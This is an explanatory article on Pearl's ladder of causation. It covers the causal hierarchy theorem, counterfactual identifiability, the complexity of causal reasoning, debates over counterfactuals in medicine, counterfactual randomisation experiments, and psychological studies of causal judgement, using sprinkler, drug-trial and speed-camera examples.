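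A richer notation doesn't always express more. For example, we could ask how slippery the pavement would be with the sprinkler off if it were still as wet as the sprinkler would have made it. This question puts one counterfactual inside another, but Bareinboim and colleagues show that every statement of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary one on the third rung. They compare the problem to counting infinite sets. There are more real numbers than fractions, as we might expect, but there are only as many fractions as whole numbers. The extra notation on the upper rungs might likewise have added nothing, so the difference between the rungs needed a proof.

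### Collapse and measure zero

Two models agree on a rung if exactly the same statements in that rung's language are true in both. For a given true model, a higher rung *collapses* into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher. Any model that fit all the lower-rung facts would then give correct higher-rung answers, even if its equations were wrong. Correlations would be enough for every conclusion about actions if the second rung collapsed into the first, and experiments would be enough to answer every counterfactual question if the third collapsed into the second.

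Formally, the theorem is that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line across a dartboard has no area, so a dart with an infinitely fine point has zero probability of landing on it, although it could land there. In the theorem, each point is a full set of counterfactual probabilities, and the space of points has many more than two dimensions. The result holds for any smooth way of choosing a point at random, meaning one that doesn't concentrate probability on particular points or lines.

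If we consider only the sprinkler and the pavement, there are eight kinds of day. The sprinkler is on or off, and the pavement would be wet either way, dry either way, wet only with the sprinkler on, or wet only with it off. The shares of these eight kinds add up to 1, so seven can vary independently. The diary gives three independent constraints on these shares, and an experiment with the sprinkler on and off gives two more. Two quantities remain undetermined unless certain shares are exactly zero.

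### Same observations, different experiments

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish the first two rungs using two models of a medical treatment. In each model, two fair coin flips determine whether a patient gets the treatment and whether they recover. In the *inert* model, a patient gets the treatment if the first coin lands heads and recovers if the second lands heads, so the treatment has no effect. In the *helpful* model, a patient gets the treatment if the coins match. Patients recover if the first coin lands heads, and treated patients also recover if the second coin lands heads.

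| Coins in the helpful model | Treated? | What happens | If we treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| tails, tails | yes | dies | dies |
| tails, heads | no | dies | recovers |
| heads, tails | no | recovers | recovers |
| heads, heads | yes | recovers | recovers |

In both models, each combination of treatment and outcome occurs in a quarter of the patients. The recovery rate is therefore 1/2 among both treated and untreated patients, and even a researcher with unlimited records would find treatment and recovery independent. Yet in the helpful model, treating everyone raises the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. This benefit doesn't appear in the records because the patients whom the treatment would save, those with tails and then heads, never receive it.

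Every structural model has a rival that matches its observations but disagrees about some intervention, so observations alone never settle every question on the second rung. The proof has two cases. If some variable in the true model affects another, we can build a rival in which a single background variable determines everything and no observed variable affects any other. For the pavement, this hidden variable would determine each day's complete state of affairs, with the probabilities from the original tables. The rival's diary would match the real one, but switching the sprinkler on would leave the probability of a wet pavement at 0.663 instead of raising it to 0.9315. If no variable in the true model affects any other, we can instead add an effect that does not show in the observations, as the helpful model does.

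### Same experiments, different counterfactuals

Suppose the researcher runs a randomised trial in which half the treated patients recover, and so do half the untreated patients. This rules out the helpful model, but not a third, *mixed* model. In this model, as in the inert one, the first coin determines who gets the treatment. Treated patients recover if the second coin lands heads, but untreated patients recover if it lands tails.

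| Second coin | Inert: if treated | Inert: if untreated | Mixed: if treated | Mixed: if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | dies | dies | dies | recovers |
| heads | recovers | recovers | recovers | dies |

The inert and mixed models give the same probabilities for all records and every possible experiment, but they differ on what would have happened to a patient who received the treatment and died if she had not been treated. In both models, her second coin must have landed tails. In the inert model she would have died anyway, so the probability that she would have lived without the treatment is 0. In the mixed model that probability is 1, because the treatment kills the half of patients whose coin lands tails and saves the other half. These two effects cancel in every average. Pearl's coin-guessing game has the same structure, with the player's guess in place of the treatment.

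Proving that such rivals almost always exist is harder than it was for the lower rungs, because changing an equation usually changes the result of some experiment. The proof makes a small exchange that leaves the averages unchanged. In the model with A and B, the sprinkler was on for 4,500 of the 10,000 days. From those 4,500, we take ten days when the pavement would be wet whether the sprinkler was on or off and ten when it would be dry either way. We then swap the two groups' outcomes for the sprinkler being off.

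| Days with the sprinkler on | Original model | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Wet either way | 630 | 620 |
| Wet only with the sprinkler on | 3,483 | 3,493 |
| Dry either way | 387 | 377 |
| Wet only with the sprinkler off | 0 | 10 |
| **Total wet with it on** | 4,113 | 4,113 |
| **Total wet with it off** | 630 | 630 |

The diary and the experiment stay the same, but the probability of necessity rises from 84.7% to 84.9%. The general proof takes more care because it has to preserve the result of every experiment on every variable. It essentially requires only some probabilistic relationship between the variables, which nearly every model has.

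### When the third rung does collapse

The exchange is impossible if each setting of the cause always produces the same outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a variable X that follows a fair coin and a variable Y that always copies it, like a lamp that is lit exactly when its switch is on. Experiments show that turning the switch on always lights the lamp and turning it off always darkens it. Any model that fits these results must have the lamp always copy the switch, so if the lamp is lit now, it would have been dark with the switch off. Second-rung data therefore settle the third-rung question in this case, but first-rung data still don't settle the second-rung one, because an observer who never touched the switch could suppose that the coin controlled both the switch and the lamp.

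If the nozzle never missed, the diary and the experiment would settle every counterfactual about the sprinkler and the pavement, even without complete determinism. The pavement would be wet every day with the sprinkler on, so the only unknown would be what happens with it off.

If the lamp fails to respond to the switch once in a thousand times in each position, a randomised experiment no longer fixes the exact probability that the switch was necessary for the light, but it narrows it to between 0.999 and 1. Under the theorem, this is a separation of the rungs just as much as in the inert and mixed models, where the probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The theorem does not measure the size of the difference. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the higher-rung answers once the lower-rung answers are known.

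Known structure can also make the rungs give the same answers to a limited set of questions. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats a language model as a causal model and finds that all three rungs give the same distributions, at least for questions that condition only on the root variable, the one with no causes in the model. The rungs still differ in meaning, since an observation concerns what happened and a counterfactual concerns what might have happened. The result is compatible with the theorem, which applies to people who know the data but not the structure that produced them.

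### What the theorem leaves possible

Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" is an informal version of the theorem. It allows causal conclusions from observations if we also supply causal assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their result as a general impossibility. For instance, we can use do-calculus with a diary and a graph to calculate the effect of switching the sprinkler on. The theorem implies that we cannot get the graph, or equivalent causal assumptions, from the diary alone.

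Nor does the theorem make every higher-rung question unanswerable. It requires only that at least one stay open. Bareinboim and colleagues describe patients who choose between a human doctor and an AI system that cannot explain its decisions. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive the year, compared with 80% of those who choose the doctor. If everyone had to use the AI, however, about 89% would survive, compared with 94% if everyone had to see the doctor. Their model implies these figures for 1,600 patients:

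| Survivors | 1,200 who would choose the AI | 400 who would choose the doctor | All 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the AI treats them | 1,080 | 340 | 1,420 |
| If the doctor treats them | 1,180 | 320 | 1,500 |

Hospital records give the 1,080 and the 320, and a randomised trial gives the totals. Subtraction then gives the 340 and the 1,180, the numbers of patients who would survive under the treatment they didn't choose. Both groups do better with that other treatment. Assigning it to them would save 1,520 patients, more than giving everyone the same treatment, whichever it was, and more than the 1,400 who survive when patients choose for themselves.

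In Pearl's notation, the 340 and the 1,180 belong on the third rung because they combine a patient's actual choice with a hypothetical treatment that differs from it. Wu and Wang place such quantities on the second rung because they depend only on the distribution of one outcome at a time within each group. The two regard this as a difference of convention that does not affect what researchers can estimate. The records and the trial do not determine how many patients would have each combination of outcomes under the AI and the doctor. Among the 1,200 who would choose the AI, between 100 and 120 would die with the AI but live with the doctor, and more data of the same kinds would not narrow that range.

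Some experiments do reach the third rung directly. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study systems in which different mechanisms can receive different versions of the same input for the same individual. An experimenter might change an applicant's stated age on the form one interviewer reads but not on another's. Park and Lee require researchers to state explicitly which changes of this kind they can make, because a counterfactual can be mathematically well defined but impossible to stage.

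### Assumptions that exclude only "negligible" cases

Ibeling and Icard, who had helped prove the theorem, later asked in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) whether data could ever show that a collapse had occurred. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests on larger and larger samples for which the chance of accepting the hypothesis stays below a fixed bound if it is false and approaches 1 if it is true.

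A single miss proves that the nozzle sometimes misses, so that hypothesis is verifiable. Even a million successes in a row don't prove that it never misses, because we would expect the same result from a nozzle that misses once in a billion times. The verifiable hypotheses are the *open* sets in topology, which means that if a distribution satisfies one, so does every distribution close enough to it. The hypothesis that the nozzle never misses is not open, because a nozzle that occasionally misses can have a distribution arbitrarily close to that of one that never does.

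Ibeling and Icard proved that the experimental results from which every counterfactual follows form a *meager* set. Such a set is a countable union of pieces, each of which misses some smaller region inside every region of the space. A meager set in this space contains no open set except the empty one, so even someone with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment could never verify that those experiments determine every counterfactual. Any assumption strong enough to yield arbitrary counterfactuals from observations and experiments is therefore unverifiable too. Knowing the order in which the variables take their values, such as the sprinkler before the pavement, doesn't change this.

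The proof gives a condition that guarantees the probabilities of causation remain undetermined. In the sprinkler example, the pavement must have been wet on some of the days when the sprinkler was on and dry on others, and it must also be true that it would have been wet on some of those days and dry on others if the sprinkler had been off. The pavement easily meets this condition, which fails only if one of these outcomes has a probability of exactly zero.

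People often defend causal assumptions by pointing out that they exclude only a set of measure zero. Faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations, is the usual example. Ibeling and Icard reply that small sets are not all alike and that it is reasonable to ask for a further reason to ignore one of them. People who defend faithfulness in this way fix the graph and draw only the numbers in its tables at random. If we instead draw the joint distribution at random without fixing a graph, the distributions in the pavement example that make the sprinkler and rain independent within each season also form a set of measure zero, because independence requires exact equalities. By the same standard, we would have to ignore the independence that serves as evidence for the graph.

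Exact determinism may be more common among machines than the theorem's "measure zero" suggests, because engineers design lamps to turn on and off with their switches. Ibeling and Icard's result doesn't depend on how often collapse occurs. Someone who assumes the lamp is perfectly reliable may be right, but needs a reason other than the test results, such as knowledge of the wiring.

### Neural networks that fit the data perfectly

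Neural networks can approximate any function to any accuracy, so it might seem that a large enough network, trained on enough data, would learn the true structural model. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, showed that this confuses what a network can represent with what it can learn. They defined a *neural causal model*, a structural model in which each equation is a neural network and each background variable is a random number between 0 and 1. They then proved two results about it:

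- For every structural model with finitely many possible states, some neural causal model matches it on all three rungs.
- For almost every structural model, some neural causal model matches it perfectly on a lower rung but not on a higher one.

A network trained on the pavement diary could therefore reproduce every observed proportion and still be wrong about what happens when someone turns the sprinkler on. One set of weights might put the probability of a wet pavement in that case at 0.9315, and another at 0.663. The training data give no reason to prefer either, and neither a larger network nor a longer diary would help. The paper describes similar limits for other flexible classes of functions, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

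Xia and colleagues address this by building the causal graph into the network's structure, so that training considers only models whose interventions respect the graph. An effect is then identifiable with neural causal models exactly when it is identifiable from the graph by traditional methods. Given a graph, which must come from another source, their algorithm decides whether the data and the graph determine an effect and, if they do, estimates it.

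### How the cost of reasoning grows

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that no amount of computing can make up for missing information. Complexity theorists study how much computing each rung requires when the information is there. They do this through satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of statements in one of the three languages can all be true in some structural model. In the pavement example, the figures from the diary and the experiment are satisfiable together. They stop being satisfiable if we add that the probability of necessity is below 0.8, because the figures imply that it is at least 0.847.

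The answer depends on the rung and on the arithmetic the statements may use. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) calls these the depth and the breadth of the hierarchy. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) completed the following table. The problem in each cell is complete for the class shown, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

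| Arithmetic allowed | Association | Intervention | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | NP | NP | NP |
| Addition and multiplication | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Addition, with a summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Addition and multiplication, with a summation sign | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo established the first entry, for association with addition, in 1990. In 2022, Mossé, Ibeling and Icard showed that the upper rungs in that row are no harder, and established the whole second row. The class ∃ℝ contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. In these two rows, reasoning about what would have happened is no harder, in the worst case, than reasoning about plain probabilities.

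The summation sign matters because theorists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its statements. Adjusting for the season means adding up two terms, but adjusting for thirty two-valued variables means adding up about a billion. A summation sign fits that sum on one line, so nobody has to write out every term and make the problem enormous before the computation starts. Van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz introduced the class succ-∃ℝ in 2023 for compact descriptions of exponentially large polynomial systems. They proved the entries for association and intervention in the last row, and Dörfler and colleagues added the one for counterfactuals.

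The third row is the only one in which the cost rises from rung to rung, and Dörfler and colleagues explain each increase:

- **Association:** a sum over all values of the variables can count how many assignments make a logical formula true. Together with the search for a model, this gives NP^PP, the same class as finding the most probable setting of chosen variables in a Bayesian network.
- **Intervention:** a variable can respond to the values that we set for earlier ones, so a statement can encode a chain of "for every" and "there is" conditions. Problems of that kind are complete for PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. An algorithm can check one intervention at a time without storing the whole model.
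- **Counterfactuals:** a single statement can compare several interventions on the same occasion, so checking them separately is no longer enough. The algorithm has to guess and hold an entire model, which may be exponentially large. This gives NEXP, the class of search problems in which checking a candidate may take exponential time.

The increase is strict only if these three classes are different, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved. It disappears when multiplication is allowed, because even questions of association then become as hard as counterfactual ones in the worst case. Restricting the statements can make the problem easier again. On the first rung, Dörfler and colleagues show that the third row's problem drops back to NP if the events inside the probabilities contain no negation, since each sum then just removes a variable. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability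 in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* looks for further restrictions that would make the problem manageable.

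## Whether counterfactuals need a rung of their own

The hierarchy theorem shows that experiments almost always leave some counterfactual questions open. It doesn't show that anyone can reason about actions without also reasoning about counterfactuals, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks nobody can. In his 2019 review of *The Book of Why* for Boston Review, he accepted the step from association to intervention but thought Pearl was "trying to make more rungs to his ladder than there are".

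### Maudlin's lamp

Maudlin imagines someone holding a fragile Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around her head. She could let go of the lamp to swat the fly, but she holds on because she foresees that the lamp would shatter. She believes that dropping the lamp would break it, and she knows that she didn't drop it, so she is committed to the counterfactual that it would have shattered if she had let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can reach the second rung without being able to reason on the third.

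Pearl replied within days in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), published on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He agrees that we *can* describe the effect of an action with a counterfactual, but says we don't have to. For questions about population averages, erasing arrows is enough, as it was for the 0.9315 probability of a wet pavement. The same method covers combined actions and actions that depend on what someone has observed, and a randomised trial can check the results. Pearl adds that some counterfactuals can't be translated into do(x). His examples are whether a drug caused Joe's death and whether an employer is guilty of sex discrimination, which depends on separating the direct influence of an applicant's sex from its influence through factors such as qualifications.

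The two men mean different things by a counterfactual. Dörfler and colleagues point out that an event on the third rung can involve both the actual and the altered versions of the mechanism, while an event on the second rung involves only one. "The lamp shatters if dropped" needs only the altered version. Adding what really happened brings in the actual version, but this can't change the answer if the lamp is certain to shatter when dropped.

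The sprinkler is less predictable, so it shows where the difference begins. Suppose the owner tosses a coin to decide whether to run the sprinkler, and as a result he switches it on. He believed beforehand that the pavement would be wet with probability 0.315 if he left the sprinkler off. Until he looks at the pavement, he should give the same probability that it would have been wet with the sprinkler off, as Maudlin says. If he looks and finds it dry, no rain can have reached it, and that probability falls to 0. If he finds it wet, the probability rises to 0.315 / 0.9315 = 0.338. To calculate these figures, he has to know how the pavement would respond to both settings on the same day, which he cannot learn from any number of coin tosses.

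Maudlin is therefore right that a person who can predict the results of actions can already form simple counterfactuals, but Pearl is right that counterfactuals can require more information once the outcome is known. Maudlin's argument counts against treating the rungs as separate mental abilities, but not against using them to classify questions by the information needed to answer them.

### Dawid's objection

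The statistician Philip Dawid accepts the second rung, but in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000) he argued that we can never observe a counterfactual or test the assumptions we make about one. The inert and mixed models of a medical treatment, for example, differ only in their counterfactuals, so no evidence can favour one over the other.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, add a philosophical objection. Saying that each patient has one definite outcome with treatment and another without it assumes that the present state of the universe and the laws of physics fix the future completely. Even then, the two definite outcomes are hard to reconcile with a doctor who decides freely, or with later events that affect the patient. And a doctor who doesn't know the complete state of the universe can only use probabilities. Dawid and Senn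 would have her make a second-rung comparison, between the probability of recovery with treatment and without it, given what she knows about the patient.

Pearl accepts a large part of the case in Dawid's paper, which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* printed with comments and a rejoinder. In his reply to Maudlin, Pearl cites the paper, alongside his own work, for the method of calculating average effects without counterfactuals. Wu and Wang defend fixed individual outcomes without relying on physics, as a working assumption that makes questions about individuals answerable. This answers the objection about determinism but not the one about testing. Dawid accepts that attribution needs counterfactuals, so he objects mainly to using them to decide what to do.

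### Benefit and harm in medicine

That objection led to a dispute with Pearl over personalised medicine. Scott Mueller and Pearl argue that a doctor should consider how many patients a drug helps who would not otherwise recover, and how many it harms who would have recovered without it. Dawid and Senn discuss one of their examples. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. The trial alone shows that the drug helps between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between 0 and 21%. Records of people who chose for themselves differ by sex:

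| Per 1,000 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and recovered | 490 | 190 |
| Took the drug and did not recover | 210 | 510 |
| Declined it and recovered | 210 | 210 |
| Declined it and did not recover | 90 | 90 |

According to the trial, 490 men would recover if everyone took the drug. The men who chose it account for all 490, so none of the 300 who declined it would have recovered with it. Without the drug, 210 men would recover. The men who declined it account for all 210, so none of those who took it would have recovered without it. The drug therefore helps 490 men and harms 210. Among women, the same reasoning shows that all 300 who declined the drug would have recovered with it, and that none of the 700 who took it would have recovered without it. The drug helps 280 women and harms none.

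Mueller and Pearl regard this as a reason for more caution with men. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously might treat a group only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. Men fail this test, since their probability of benefit is 49% and their probability of harm is 21%. But if doctors withhold the drug from all 1,000 men, only 210 recover instead of 490, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

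An example from Wu and Wang makes the case for counting harm more plausible. In each of two groups of patients, 40% survive without a treatment and 60% with it. In one group, the treatment saves 20% and kills nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%. Someone who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one has a reason to treat the groups differently, even though the same share survives in both. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, reply that policies based on this preference will generally lead to more deaths. They also dispute the claim that the preference naturally fits medical ethics and the law.

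If the doctor asks each man which option he would choose and follows his answer, 700 recover, more than if the doctor treated all of the men or none. Dawid and Senn recommend finding out a patient's preference for this reason. They regard the preference as one more fact about the patient, like age, so the doctor can use it without considering two outcomes for the same person.

They also doubt that the subtraction would be reliable in practice, because it requires the trial and the records to cover similar people. In the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. But the patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and results differed between the parts even among patients who took lumiracoxib. The average effect of a drug may carry over from one population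 to another when the recovery rates do not, and a doctor who only wants to maximise recoveries needs to know only whether that effect is positive or negative.

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's proposal "utterly meaningless". Mueller and Pearl published an "alternative perspective" on the meaning of harm, and *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replied to it. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) addresses the formal basis for preferences of this kind. The disagreement is partly about values, so more data on recovery could not resolve it. A doctor who cares only about how many patients recover can choose a treatment without the third rung, but one who gives extra weight to harm needs it and has to accept fewer recoveries in some cases.

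### Potential outcomes and single worlds

Many statisticians begin with counterfactuals and give them no separate rung. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974. In this approach, the pavement has two potential outcomes each day, wet(on) and wet(off), whatever the owner does. The effect of the sprinkler is the average difference between them. We see only one each day, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. Pearl complains that the leading textbooks of this school don't distinguish interventions from counterfactuals.

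Some of its members draw a different line, between claims about one hypothetical world and claims that combine several. In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins introduced single-world intervention graphs, which show potential outcomes on a causal graph. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain how to draw one. We split the variable we want to set into two halves. One half is the value it would take by itself, and it keeps the incoming arrows. The other half is the value we impose, and it keeps the outgoing arrows. Everything downstream of the imposed value becomes a potential outcome. If we impose "off" on the sprinkler, the graph is:

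- season → sprinkler
- season → rain → wet(off)
- off → wet(off) → slippery(off)

The sprinkler and wet(off) are independent given the season, because the only path between them runs through the season. So we can work out how often the pavement would have been wet with the sprinkler off *on the days when the owner ran it*. Of those days, 88.9% fall in the dry season and 11.1% in the rainy one. With the sprinkler off, the pavement is wet on 9% of dry-season days and 54% of rainy-season days. The weighted average is 0.889 × 0.09 + 0.111 × 0.54 = 0.140, which matches the earlier calculation from the full equations. Wang and colleagues note that do(x) notation can't express this quantity, because it combines the owner's actual choice with a different imposed one, but we can still calculate it from a diary and a graph.

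The graph gives no answer for days when the sprinkler was on *and the pavement was wet*, because that would require both wet(on) and wet(off), which never appear together in a single-world graph. The restriction is deliberate, because assumptions that link different worlds are hard to test. Wang and colleagues count them for a model with three two-valued variables, such as the season, the sprinkler and the pavement. The model covers the season, what the owner would do in each season, and how the pavement would respond to each of the four combinations of season and sprinkler. These are seven yes-or-no quantities, so describing their joint distribution takes 2⁷ − 1 = 127 numbers. Assuming no unmeasured confounding reduces this to 123. Pearl usually assumes that the background variables are independent of one another, which reduces it to 19.

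The difference is 104 extra constraints, none of which we need to calculate the average effect. Most of them connect different worlds. One implies that what the owner would do in a rainy season is independent of how the pavement would respond in a dry season. No day belongs to both seasons, so even a randomised experiment could not test this.

Pearl's stronger assumptions do make more questions answerable. Suppose that a camera issues speeding tickets automatically, and an auditor suspects that it penalises red cars. The colour of a car might affect the camera's decision directly. It might also affect how fast the car goes, because other drivers react to it. To isolate the direct effect, the auditor asks how often a driver would get a ticket if the car were red but its speed were what it would have been in blue. With independent background variables, the answer is the sum over speeds of:

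P(ticket|red, speed) × P(speed|blue)

Robins's weaker model does not justify this formula, because the question combines a driver's speed in a blue car with the camera's response to a red one. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, had already linked different types of intervention to the questions that each model can answer.

### Choosing a credible model

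Peter Aronow and Fredrik Sävje think this debate neglects a more basic difficulty. In their 2020 review of *The Book of Why*, they argue that the central problem for scientists is finding a valid causal model, not expressing or analysing one. The book explicitly takes the model as given. Scientists who disagree about the model can use a graph to locate their disagreement exactly, but not to settle it.

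Their example is the 1950s argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer, and Jerome Cornfield disagreed. Each could have drawn his own graph, but they already understood each other's position. Cornfield made progress with a sensitivity analysis, which examines how far a hidden confounder could affect the conclusion, so people could accept his argument without agreeing on a graph. Fisher turned out to be right that genes influence both smoking and cancer, but the influence is weak. A graph cannot show that an arrow is weak, so by Pearl's calculus nobody could have made progress until someone had identified and measured the genes.

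Aronow and Sävje value experiments for a similar reason. A sceptic can check whether the researchers followed the protocol without first accepting a theory of what causes what. The two also report that Robins left out Pearl's extra assumptions because he found them too strong for his applications and impossible to verify, even by experiment. Aronow and Sävje's complaint gives scientists a reason to ask how many third-rung questions they can answer by experiment instead of by assumption, but it doesn't favour merging the rungs, because it covers questions about actions as well as counterfactuals.

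### Experiments on the third rung

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, show that experiments can reach a good deal of the counterfactual rung. They start from the physical limit that a person or other unit can go through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and respond to the same situation without it. But an experimenter can sometimes send different values of the same cause to different mechanisms, as in Park and Lee's example of two interviewers who see different ages for the same applicant. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this procedure *counterfactual randomisation*. It leaves a variable's natural value in place and changes only what chosen mechanisms receive, whereas ordinary randomisation replaces the natural value everywhere.

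The auditor can use it on the speed camera:

1. Film cars in traffic, with their real colours and speeds.
2. Recolour each car at random in the footage.
3. Give the footage to the automated system and record which drivers get tickets.

When a blue car appears red in the footage, its speed is still that of a blue car, but the system responds to it as a red one. If a car's colour is unrelated to the other causes of speeding and tickets, the ticket rate for these cars is the one the auditor wanted. Subtracting the ticket rate for cars that are blue both on the road and in the footage gives the direct effect of colour. The auditor doesn't need Pearl's assumption that the background variables are independent. For example, an unrecorded obstacle in the road that affected both a car's speed and the system's decision would make the formula give the wrong answer, but the experiment would still work.

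Raghavan and Bareinboim also apply the procedure to a college that screens applications with two models, one for admission and one for scholarships. The college wants to ensure that an applicant who is admitted without a scholarship would not have received one if she were of another race. By putting different names on the two copies of an application, it can measure how often the models' decisions would differ in this way. In 1,000 simulations, nearly half the systems trained with ordinary experimental measures of fairness still discriminated by more than five percentage points, while those trained with the counterfactual measure almost always stayed within that limit.

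These methods can also improve decisions. Another of their examples is a woman who uses a social media platform every evening, on her phone or her computer, and wants to stay within a time limit. The platform exploits her habits. Four strategies give these success rates:

| Strategy | Evenings within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 65% |
| Ignore it and use the device that is best on average | 70% |
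| Note her inclination, then choose the best device for someone with that inclination | 75% |
| Also log in on a random device to see which adverts appear, then choose | 80% |

This may answer Dawid's claim that decisions don't need counterfactuals, depending on where we draw the line between the second and third rungs. Dawid and Senn would treat the woman's inclination as a fact about her, like the men's preference for the drug. The 75% strategy belongs on the second rung by Wu and Wang's convention and on the third by Pearl's, which Raghavan and Bareinboim follow. In their simulations, an algorithm that treated the inclination and the adverts merely as extra context did much worse.

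They also give a test for which counterfactual probabilities an ideal experimenter could sample directly. The test is to list every variable that matters to the question, including intermediate steps, together with the settings each would have to respond to. If any variable appears under two different sets of settings, no experiment can sample the probability. Otherwise, some experiment can, provided the experimenter can change what each mechanism receives.

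The owner could write down each morning whether he would run the sprinkler, then toss a coin to decide whether it runs. On days when he wrote "yes" and the coin toss kept it off, the pavement would be wet 14.0% of the time, so he can measure that counterfactual directly. But the pair wet(on) and wet(off) fails the test, and so does the pair wet(on) and slippery(off), because slippery(off) depends on wet(off).

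### Rungs between two and three

Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, use this boundary to define two intermediate rungs, 2.25 and 2.5. The car example shows what each one adds:

| Rung | What the experimenter can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Assign a colour and lose the driver's own choice | How often would drivers get tickets if every car were red? |
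| 2.25 | Record the driver's choice, then assign one colour for all purposes | How often would drivers who chose blue get tickets in red cars? |
| 2.5 | Assign different colours for different purposes | How often would drivers get tickets if the camera saw red and other drivers saw blue? |
| Rest of 3 | No experiment is possible | How many drivers would get a ticket in a red car but not in a blue one? |

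The same causal graph implies more when we read it on a higher rung. Suppose diet affects both weight and cholesterol, which have no other common cause. On rung 2.5, the graph implies that a person's usual diet, her weight on one assigned diet and her cholesterol on another are independent. An experimenter who could influence weight and cholesterol separately could test this. On the full third rung, the graph also has implications for her weight on both diets at once, which nobody can test. Yang and Bareinboim give rules of inference for the intermediate rungs, so researchers who share Robins's worry can make only assumptions that an experiment could, in principle, refute.

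The claim that no experiment reaches the third rung is therefore too broad. It holds only for questions about how the same variable would respond to different settings on the same occasion, including the probability of necessity. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that indirect methods have the same limit. Even with data from every possible experiment, no graph lets us calculate an exact answer to a question beyond rung 2.5. The proof assumes that no combination of outcomes has a probability of exactly zero. Mueller and Pearl could find exact numbers of men whom the drug helped and harmed because their case breaks this assumption, as none of the men who declined the drug would have recovered with it.

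The new kinds of data can still narrow the range of possible answers, and Raghavan and Bareinboim derive tighter bounds for some questions. In the sprinkler example, though, the bounds on the probability of necessity wouldn't change, because the owner's morning notes would only confirm the 14.0% that he can already work out from the diary and the coin-tossing experiment.

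## How people and animals reason on each rung

Pearl uses his ladder to classify questions by the information needed to answer them, and also to rank minds. Pearl and Mackenzie describe seeing, doing and imagining as three distinct abilities that a learner must master. Psychologists have tested all three, usually by describing or showing people a causal system and comparing their judgements with what a Bayesian network implies.

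### Diagnosis and prediction

If two events are equally common, each is equally good evidence for the other, because P(y|x) and P(x|y) are both the same joint probability divided by the same number. But when one event causes the other, people often think the inference from cause to effect is stronger. Tversky and Kahneman (1977), in *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, asked 175 people whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that the mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Blue eyes are about equally common in both generations, so the two probabilities are equal. Only 35 people said they were equal, while 106 favoured the inference from mother to daughter and 34 the reverse. In another question, 111 of 150 people were more confident about predicting a son's height from his father's than about predicting the father's from the son's.

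Tversky and Kahneman also asked people about two events that might happen before the end of next year, Peter installing a burglar alarm and burglars breaking into his house. Of 68 people, 56 said both that a burglary makes an alarm more probable and that an alarm makes a burglary less probable. These answers contradict each other because association is symmetrical, so if a burglary raises the probability of an alarm, an alarm must raise the probability of a burglary. Someone who learns that Peter has installed an alarm should allow for the possibility that a burglary prompted him. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people attend to what an event will cause and neglect what it reveals about the past. As statements about interventions, however, the two answers are consistent, because burglaries do lead people to buy alarms and alarms do deter burglars. People seem to have answered a question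 about P(burglary|do(alarm)) when they were asked about P(burglary|alarm).

People's preference for one direction of inference doesn't show which of their judgements are wrong. In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, Fernbach and Darlow (2009) checked for errors using 180 people and 40 short cases. For each case, some people estimated the probability of the cause, its power to produce the effect, and the probability of the effect without it. Fernbach and Darlow put these estimates into a noisy-OR model and compared the results with other people's direct judgements. Half the cases had strong alternative causes. For example, a newborn's dark skin could come from the father rather than the mother, whereas a newborn's drug addiction almost certainly comes from the mother.

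| Mean probability, in per cent | Weak alternatives | Strong alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, judged | 81.7 | 58.5 |
| Diagnosis, calculated | 79 | 61 |
| Prediction, judged | 69.6 | 75.3 |
| Prediction, calculated | 77 | 85 |

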